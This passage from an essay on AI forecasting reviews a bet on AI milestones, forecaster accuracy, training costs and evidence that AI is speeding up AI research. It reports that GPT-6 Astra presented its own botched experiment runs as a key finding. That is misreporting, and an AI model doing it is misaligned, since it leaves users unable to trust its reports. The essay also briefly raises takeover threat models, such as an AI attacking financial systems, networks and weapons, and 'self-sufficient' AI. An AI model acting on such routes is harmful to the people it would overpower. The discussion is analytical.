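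On Barnett's view, abilities will rise roughly together, so an AI close to AGI in one area won't be far behind in the others. On the critics' view, there will be a long period in which AI is excellent at computer-based work but poor at physical tasks. Events so far fit the critics' view better. AI reached the gold-medal score at the IMO, and then helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than a century, before a robot could reliably put away ten dishes.

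The way robots improved also suggests that the two kinds of skill develop separately. According to 腾讯科技, Figure built Helix 02 on an existing model trained on images and text, but trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on recordings of human activity. Helix 2.5 did far better in unfamiliar homes than an otherwise identical model trained without those recordings, so the gain came from the recordings and not from a better language model. Anthropic found that language models do much worse when they control a robot arm directly than when they work through a vision-language-action model.

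There is some connection between progress in language models and progress in robotics, though. Anthropic also found that newer language models are better at recognising when a movement proposed by the robot model will fail. The newer models still slightly reduce the robot model's performance on tasks it can do alone, but the strongest ones help with tasks it cannot. If this continues, a general advance in AI could improve robots fairly quickly, and the period when AI is brilliant at intellectual work but clumsy at physical tasks would be short.

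None of this refutes Barnett, because AGI has not arrived. He could say that the missing robot is one more sign that it is not imminent. Only AGI arriving before dish robots would prove him wrong, and by then it would be too late for a forecast. But his reason for being baffled has become harder to defend. He thought that AGI without these abilities would come "pretty much out of nowhere", but a steady run of results in mathematics and programming would give plenty of warning even without progress in robotics.

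What the robot would show depends largely on what AGI is supposed to do. If AGI only has to match people at cognitive work, it doesn't need hands, and AI research is mostly cognitive work. Evidence that AI already speeds up that research supports the first step of the critics' argument. Their second step, from better AI to a transformed world, is less certain because new chips need factories and new drugs need trials. For a while, though, people could do the physical work under an AI's direction, the reverse of Tau's operators directing a robot.

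The critics were also thinking more about a takeover than about economic growth. One reader asked how an AI could take over without physical abilities, and suggested that it might attack financial systems, computer networks and computer-controlled weapons. An AI could do all of this while still depending on people to keep its power stations running.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, has proposed a milestone at which that dependence would end. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes "self-sufficient" AI, which runs its own mines, factories and robots. If a plague killed every human, it could still repair its equipment, maintain its power supply and keep expanding. It would have to dig up quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips.

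Self-sufficient AI would need physical skill. Repairing a power station involves cramped spaces, unfamiliar parts and a wide range of tools, so it is much harder than unloading a dishwasher. Rivière and Denain found that by February 2026 no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, and that robots could do only parts of assembling IKEA furniture. These limits are good evidence that self-sufficient AI is still some way off, but weaker evidence about how many years it will take, because an AI that could do research could also do research on robots.

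## How did the bet end, and how well did forecasters predict the scores?

Barnett conceded the bet on 16 March 2023, less than a year after offering it, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. AI had not clearly met any of the seven conditions by either date. On a strict reading, the takers did not win until July 2025, when AI met a second milestone, IMO gold, having already met MATH. Many others also underestimated these scores, including forecasters with excellent track records.

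### Two early concessions

In November 2022, Barnett added a note to the offer saying that he would probably lose. He later wrote that the bet had been a bad one even for someone with medium or long timelines. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 with an average of 86.4% on MMLU, and readers began to say that the takers had won. One said that the MMLU milestone had been met, and Barnett asked whether OpenAI had published a score for every subject, as the terms required. Another thought that a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might meet the training-run condition. Barnett replied that the condition concerned the cost of a single training run, and a supercomputer can be used for many.

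He was right on both points but didn't want to spend years arguing them. In the comments under Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, he wrote that he was thinking of paying out just to avoid a long series of premature victory claims. When he conceded, he said he hadn't lost yet but very probably would, and that winning on a technicality wouldn't be interesting.

He didn't ask Besiroglu to concede too. Besiroglu conceded nine months later, and the note of his concession doesn't include a reason. One of the takers accepted the early payment but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor", and promised to spend it on equipment for AI safety research.

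### The seven conditions on paper

| Milestone | 1 January 2026 | 5 December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU above 80% in every subject | Unclear | Unclear | No model on Stanford's leaderboard passed in 2024, and errors in the answer key make an honest pass nearly impossible |
| Training run of 10^30 operations or $1 billion | Unclear | Probably met | The largest known run is far below 10^30 operations but probably above $1 billion at rental prices |
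| MATH above 90% | Met | Met | OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% in September 2024 |
| APPS above 80% on competition problems | Unclear | Unclear | Developers of leading models advertise other programming scores |
| IMO gold medal | Met | Met | Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold score in July 2025 |
| Dish-handling robot | Not met | Not met | Figure's robot was too slow and had no published error rate |
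| Tesla's self-driving software | Undocumented | Undocumented | Tesla's crash rates leave out the mistakes that drivers prevented |

Two milestones were enough, so Tomás B. won the 2026 bet with about five months to spare. The 2030 bet used the same list, so Helm-Burger won at the same time.

The IMO result is more secure than the MATH result. For MATH, o1 was scored on MATH-500, and OpenAI had trained an earlier model on the other 4,500 test problems. A strict judge would want to know whether o1 had also trained on those, or on copies of any of the problems from the internet. If the judge rejected every MATH score whose developer couldn't rule this out, the IMO medal would be the only milestone clearly met, and the 2026 bet could have depended on the price of a training run.

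### The billion-dollar training run

Epoch AI counts the arithmetic operations used in a model's initial training and any later fine-tuning. When a developer doesn't publish a total, Epoch AI can estimate it from the hardware and how long it ran, as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains.

At the start of 2026, the largest known training run was probably xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It already held the record in September 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked when somebody would reach 10^27. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, now has the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26, according to Our World in Data. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest, so there may be a larger run that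 outsiders don't know about.

Even Astra used about a thousandth of 10^30 operations. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years, and the largest run would reach 10^30 operations around the start of 2031, a year after the bet's second deadline.

The other way to meet the condition was a run worth $1 billion at the lowest price among Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services, in 2022 dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning operations into money:

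cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Their chip, Nvidia's H800, can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. They assume that ordinary training achieves 15% to 35% of this, and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to rent. At 35%, one chip does about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, Astra's training would have taken about 750 million chip-hours, which would have cost $1.1 billion at $1.50 each.

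| Training run | Operations | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | $0.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion |
| The bet's threshold | 10^30 | $1.2 trillion | $5.6 trillion |

These figures are rough. Denain and Wu chose their assumptions to study two Chinese companies. Newer chips or lower-precision arithmetic would make a run cheaper, while reinforcement learning would make it more expensive because it uses chips less efficiently. Inflation has raised the threshold to somewhat more than $1 billion in today's money. Grok 4 could fall on either side of the threshold, and Astra is probably above it.

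Estimates of what developers themselves pay are lower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's figures for the cost of energy and hardware wear during a run, which put the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But Barnett and Besiroglu specified rental prices, which must also cover the cloud company's other costs and profit.

The last row of the table shows that, at these prices, 10^30 operations would have cost about a thousand times as much as the bet's $1 billion alternative, so the 10^30 threshold never mattered. Barnett wrote in his retrospective that he would easily lose this condition if the computing used in training kept doubling every six months for another three and a half years, which is a 128-fold increase. Leading models in early 2023 used somewhat more than 10^25 operations, so the trend would have led to a few times 10^27 at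 most, and he could have lost only on cost.

### Is spending a better sign than a score?

Spending on training avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, because memorising test answers can raise a model's score but not the amount a company spends. The spending also comes before the ability it pays for. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025 and that the extra computing would bring another leap in ability. A company that has seen its own unpublished results has better information than outsiders, so its willingness to spend more is some evidence that the results were good.

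But a forecaster who looks only at the size of a training run can expect too much from the model. Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

The largest run is also a small part of what companies spend. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments and for generating training data. If a company finds a better method this way, it may get more from a smaller run, and the size of the run would then understate its progress. In early 2023, one reader thought OpenAI's new $10 billion in funding made a billion-dollar run "almost certain" by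 the end of that year, which Barnett called overconfident. The estimate supports Barnett, since even in 2024 all of OpenAI's final runs together cost about half that amount.

Total spending on computing is harder to dismiss as evidence. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rises from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But those figures include the cost of serving customers, and a company would spend heavily on a very profitable product whether or not it was close to AGI. So the likelihood ratio of high spending is probably modest. Spending is mainly useful for predicting scores a year or two ahead, and forecasters who ignored it made worse predictions.

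### A contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose group had released MATH, commissioned forecasts of AI progress through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Two tested vision, one by having models recognise actions in short videos and the other by having them label small pictures that someone had altered to fool them.

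| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the range that forecasters had given a 90% probability. Cotra and Piper recount that the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely.

The size of the miss on MATH was partly luck, because Google published Minerva's 50.3% on 30 June, the very date the forecast was for. If Google had published a day later, the record on 30 June would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. But the forecasters' 2021 prediction for June 2023 would still have been much too low, at 21% compared with an actual score of 69.6%.

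Perhaps the forecasters weren't trying very hard. The prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, and the website also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Steinhardt could check this because he had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI. They had given about a 75% chance that the score in 2026 would be lower than the one Minerva reached four years earlier.

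Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the Hypermind forecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues expected less than he did. When his group released MATH, someone told them the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

Steinhardt did much better the following year. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) he compared them with the results. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and GPT-4's MMLU score at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. The forecasters on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. In mid-2022 their median for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing systems would give 74.2%.

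He listed possible improvements, such as larger models and better training data, and estimated how many points each would add. Most of the improvements he listed for MATH happened, though he had expected only some of them to. He also overlooked that developers usually train larger models on more text, which raises scores further. Even slight doubts about each improvement on such a list add up to strong doubt about the total.

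A small group of insiders knew that GPT-4's MMLU score was high before the public did. OpenAI had the model by August 2022, seven months before it announced the score, and one forecaster withdrew from the MMLU question after learning the result months early. The other forecasters were trying to predict a number that was already partly determined.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. They predicted the answers to 172 questions and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known, and the organisers published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*,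 a summary from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI should now trust the experts more. The IMO result alone multiplies the odds in the experts' favour by 3.7, the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it (8.6% to 2.3%). Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but that assumes the outcomes were independent. Better language models contributed to all four, so the true factor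 is probably below 10.

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were even lower. They gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, and Minerva reached 50.3% while the tournament was under way. Steinhardt attributes the low forecasts to their failure to predict Minerva. He allows that some may have run out of time, but still thinks their intuitions were poor. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts.

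Discussion did not always improve the forecasts. When participants predicted the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030, the experts began far above the superforecasters and lowered their estimates after hearing the superforecasters' arguments. Both groups settled on roughly $100 million to $180 million. By mid-2026 the most expensive run had already cost several times $100 million, even by the lower of the two ways of counting, so the experts' original estimates were better than their revised ones.

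Experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament. Experts overestimated progress in climate technology more than superforecasters did. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts seem to expect quick progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI. If so, their success on the AI questions is weaker evidence of insight than it appears from the percentages.

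Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules are hard to beat on questions about rare events or slow changes, which many of the questions were. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on humanity's long-term survival deserved more trust. But the correlations between accuracy and people's estimates of various risks were all close to zero, and chance could explain every one of them. The tournament therefore doesn't show that better forecasters are more or less worried than others. Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so there might still be a link between accuracy about AI and views on AI risk.

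A more direct test among the remaining questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### What should a forecaster learn from a surprise?

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In Steinhardt's contest, the score on altered pictures was lower than forecast. Cotra and Piper describe a 2016 survey in which AI researchers expected faster progress in robotics and games than occurred, and slower progress in language. When Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, repeated the survey in mid-2022, researchers expected it to take years before AI could write a high-school history essay. Within months, ChatGPT could write one. A forecaster who concluded from this that AI was advancing quickly in every area would have been too optimistic about robots washing dishes.

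By 2025, forecasters had largely corrected the error of 2021, at least when predicting scores a year ahead. In the survey from around the start of 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecasts were about right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They were fairly close for SWE-bench Verified and for OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. They were 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, partly because some respondents expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores. The IMO medal still surprised most forecasters that summer.

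Deciding how a surprising score should change a forecast of AGI is harder. Two days after conceding, Barnett said that his forecast depended on what people meant by AGI. For AI that scores very highly in college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. For AI that radically transforms the human condition, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

He had already given the 2047 date in *Updating my AI timelines* in December 2022. There he defined transformative AI by the first year in which the world economy grows more than 30% above its previous peak, or an event of similar importance. None of the reasons he listed for the change was a benchmark score. Trying ChatGPT had convinced him that language models could reason over many steps more easily than he had thought, and that he had been bad at finding the right prompts for GPT-3. A model of AI progress he had built gave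 a median of 2037. He had also thought more about AI speeding up AI research and about companies raising their training budgets to $10 billion or more, and had noticed that almost everybody else was shortening their timelines.

One reader thought the change was far too small. The reader argued that the bet was meant to test the claim in the 2022 alarm that dangerous AI might be three to seven years away, and that slow progress would have refuted that claim. Since Barnett had conceded almost three years early, the reader argued, he should now accept the claim and expect AGI between 2025 and 2029.

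This doesn't follow. Someone who had put the danger at 30% and two milestones at 75% could have raised their estimate of the danger to 40% at most. The reader had better reason to think that Barnett had been badly wrong about speed and should doubt his other forecasts too. He had moved his distant date by 23 years, more than four times as far as the near one. The near date may still have been too late, since Cotra and Piper noted in 2023 that GPT-4 was already doing fairly well in college classes.

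Barnett replied that regulation, war or other setbacks could keep very impressive software from transforming the human condition for a long time. He thought there was a good chance of no major delay, in which case the transformation would come in the 2030s. His most likely year was about 2034, well before his median.

Both can be true if, for example, the transformation has a 36% chance of coming in the 2030s, a 40% chance of being delayed until the 2040s or 2050s, with each year equally likely, and a 24% chance of coming later or never. The 2030s are then easily the most likely decade, but the median is about 2047.

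So the dispute was partly about how long such delays would last. Barnett had once imagined that regulation would hold AI back by 20 years, and by December 2022 he expected 3 to 10. One reader doubted that even a 100% tax on AI chips would delay AGI by more than months. Such a tax halves the computing that a given budget can buy, and the reader thought that better chips and algorithms together were doubling effective computing more than once a year. Barnett gave more than a 10% chance to harsher controls, which would cut the effective computing available to the largest developers by over 99%. Making up for a hundredfold cut takes between six and seven doublings, or about six and a half years at one doubling a year and a little over three years at two. Both are within his 3-to-10-year range. But a government would have to impose the controls first, and other countries would have to go along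 with them.

Another reader objected that regulation stopping companies from replacing workers with AI would delay the economic transformation but hardly affect when AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe. Barnett had largely granted this when he wrote that AI could probably be general and dangerous well before it could raise growth above 30% a year. The alarm of 2022 was about danger, so the reader who wanted him to replace 2047 with 2025–2029 was comparing dates for two different events. Barnett could have been right about 2047 even if the alarm was also right.

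## Has transformative AI followed the scores?

Transformative AI had not arrived by early December 2026, about sixteen months after the takers won the bet. The world economy was still growing by a few per cent a year, far below the 30% that Barnett had used as his marker. This is only weak evidence against his critics, who said that passing such tests by 2026 would mean AGI was not many years off. The 2022 alarm allowed until 2029. But some effects should appear earlier. The critics expected AI to help make better AI before it reached human level, and anyone who thinks high scores show general ability should also expect AI to start taking over ordinary work. There is fairly good evidence of the first effect and much less of the second.

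### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

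They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

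METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

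Outsiders cannot check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even the people who saw that evidence were unsure how to interpret it. The index is still public, but it consists of benchmark scores, so it shows that scores are rising faster but not that high scores lead to anything else. The estimate of AI's own contribution would show that, but it is the part of the assessment that depends most on METR's judgement.

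The result surprised people well placed to predict it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) According to Mowshowitz, the trend is hard to see from outside because the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including its unreleased models makes that reading implausible.

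nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments on LessWrong, offers a different explanation. The best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models such as o1, which think at length before answering. The acceleration then was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused this second acceleration, one might expect progress at the frontier to have doubled twice, but each company has doubled its pace only once. Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of reasoning models a year later.

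METR's figure of 1.4 for all companies fits this explanation fairly well. In 2027, Anthropic's pace should stay at about twice the old rate if the company was catching up, but should keep rising as the models improve if AI is causing the speedup.

How much the finding should shorten timelines depends on which explanation is right. Suppose there was a 70% chance of seeing such an acceleration by now if AGI is near, and a 20% chance if it is far. The likelihood ratio is 3.5. If late reasoning models had a 50% chance of producing the same pattern even when AGI is far, the ratio falls to 1.4.

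Anthropic has a safety threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for acceleration, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

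### What does OpenAI's pretraining record add?

Later that month OpenAI published figures that depend much less on benchmarks. They concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same private sample of its own code.

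*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the old rate, a model gave the right token about 2% more probability than a model from the year before. At the new rate, it gave about 17% more. Nine months at the new rate reduce loss more (0.12) than four years at the old one (0.09). Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

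Again there is a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI saved up improvements and then released them together. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president had described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the average over the whole period is more informative than either line. That average is about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the old rate instead of seven times.

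Loss is also a poor measure of what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write software, solve science problems and behave as assistants. The broader capability indices also don't show the sharp break seen in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the measures disagree because models differ in how well they use a long run of output, while loss measures only one token at a time. Until somebody confirms this, forecasters have one measure that suggests an abrupt acceleration at OpenAI and others that do not.

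### Can AI decide which experiments to run?

Writing code faster helps research only up to a point. Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding and half on everything else, and every result needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding took no time, they could at most double their output. A reader of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, described the same limit in product development. The reader said AI let their team test more ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

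*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a model's judgement in choosing useful experiments and learning from the results, rather than its coding. The model may only describe an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. The eight tasks include choosing training data and protecting models against hostile prompts, and the researchers keep them private to avoid contamination.

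The researchers recruited 24 experts from organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts worked under the same limits and with the same AI writing their code. At least two attempted each task, and the researchers compared models with the best attempt. If that attempt took 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

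Since December 2025 the multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can hold because scores rise slowly towards the end of a run, so a model that is slightly better than the expert can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. The first trend matters more if a shortage of chips limits AI research, and the second matters more if AI research depends on results that nobody can yet reach.

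None of the 540 final solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts invented nothing either. They tuned a known recipe in 20% of their solutions, combined known parts in 72% and modified a part in 8%. The test is probably too short for inventions, so it can't show whether AI is capable of them or, as critics could argue, only recombines what people have published.

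Real research is also less tidy than these tasks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts had not attempted the harder version. The models also checked for chance variation less carefully than the best experts, who began by repeating a run to see how much its score varied and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

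TasteVal gives everyone the problem to solve, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It estimates that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. AI can carry out a given line of research efficiently, but there is still little evidence that it can choose a good one.

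### What happens when AI does ordinary jobs?

Epoch AI's staff tested models on their own work, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, of six models tested on 11 tasks, the best met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their ECI scores are nearly the same. This 17-point gap suggests that benchmark scores are a poor measure of readiness for this kind of work.

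The October report, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), describes how models failed at some tasks. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered chart that no designer there would have submitted. But Epoch AI dropped a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

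The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. A project counts as automated if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best system automated 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, eight months later according to The Decoder. Better software around the models contributed to the increase, so the models themselves improved somewhat less than the scores did.

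One of Hong and colleagues' readers pointed out that GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten abilities that *A Definition of AGI* uses to measure progress towards AGI, but automated only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the index. About 46% of the failures on the index were work of unprofessional quality, and another 36% were incomplete or unusable files. So most failures were in parts of a job that exam questions don't test.

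Software development is the work where people most expected AI to save time. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster.

In a larger follow-up trial by METR (2026), developers from the first study finished about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though chance could explain either figure. Many developers also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial may have underestimated the benefit. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to the tools of late 2026, but it still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI saves them time.

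That weakens the many surveys in which workers report large gains. METR (2026) tried to improve on them by asking 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI, rather than how much time it saved. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data may save days of work, but if the display wasn't worth building by hand, it adds much less value than the time saved suggests. The answers are still self-reports, which is also why METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its February models were not automating research. The staff survey also had a small sample, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

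AI's effects across the economy are modest. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and more than 60% do in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. A company could be among them even if AI had raised its profit by a fraction of a per cent.

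AI companies' own revenue has grown much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an 8-fold annual rate in early 2026. But the growth has not been steady. OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed in the two months to the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

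### Why are the effects smaller than the scores?

AI can do well on tests but save little time at work. Suppose, for example, that a task takes a person an hour, and checking an AI's attempt takes 15 minutes. If the attempt fails, the person does the task from scratch.

| Chance that the AI's attempt is good enough | Average time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63 minutes | None (3 minutes lost) |
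| 50% | 45 minutes | 25% |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 65% |
| 99%, without checking | Under 1 minute | 99% |

The first AI would score 20% on a benchmark, but a sensible employer would not use it. The largest saving comes when the AI is reliable enough that nobody checks its work. Hong and colleagues explain the weak economic effects of AI the same way. A person still has to find and correct the mistakes in an output that meets 65% of the requirements, so AI takes over a task only when it meets nearly all the requirements.

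On this explanation, benchmarks overstate what AI can do because they tend to use short tasks that a computer can grade, and developers train their models for them. If that is the main cause of the gap, AI will still fail at longer, vaguer work in organisations that are eager to use it and know how. Staff at Epoch AI found this, and slow adoption can't explain their results because they had the latest models and every reason to use them.

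Other people think companies are slow to use AI because they have to rewrite procedures, retrain staff, satisfy lawyers and work out who is responsible for mistakes. If this is the main cause, early adopters should be pulling ahead, and the economy would keep changing for years even if no better model came out. The difference between computing firms and others in the Census figures fits this view. McKinsey's flat profit figure fits it less well, unless most firms are still paying for the reorganisation.

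A third explanation is that the effects begin inside AI companies. These companies have the best models before anyone else, can run them on enormous amounts of computing power, and employ the people best able to use them. They also have many problems with measurable answers, such as whether a change lowers a model's loss. On this view, AI research should accelerate while the rest of the economy looks normal, and rapid change should follow once much better models come out. METR's assessment is the best evidence for this view. However, the rapid change outside AI research has not happened yet, and drug trials, factories and courts could still delay it.

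| Main cause of the gap | What should happen next | What the gap says about timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks are easier than work | AI takes over tasks one by one as it becomes reliable at them | AGI is further off than scores suggest |
| Firms adopt slowly | Early adopters pull ahead, and effects grow even without better models | Little about AGI, but transformative AI will come later than the ability to produce it |
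| Effects start in AI research | AI progress keeps accelerating, and wider effects follow suddenly | Almost nothing, because the gap would exist even shortly before AGI |

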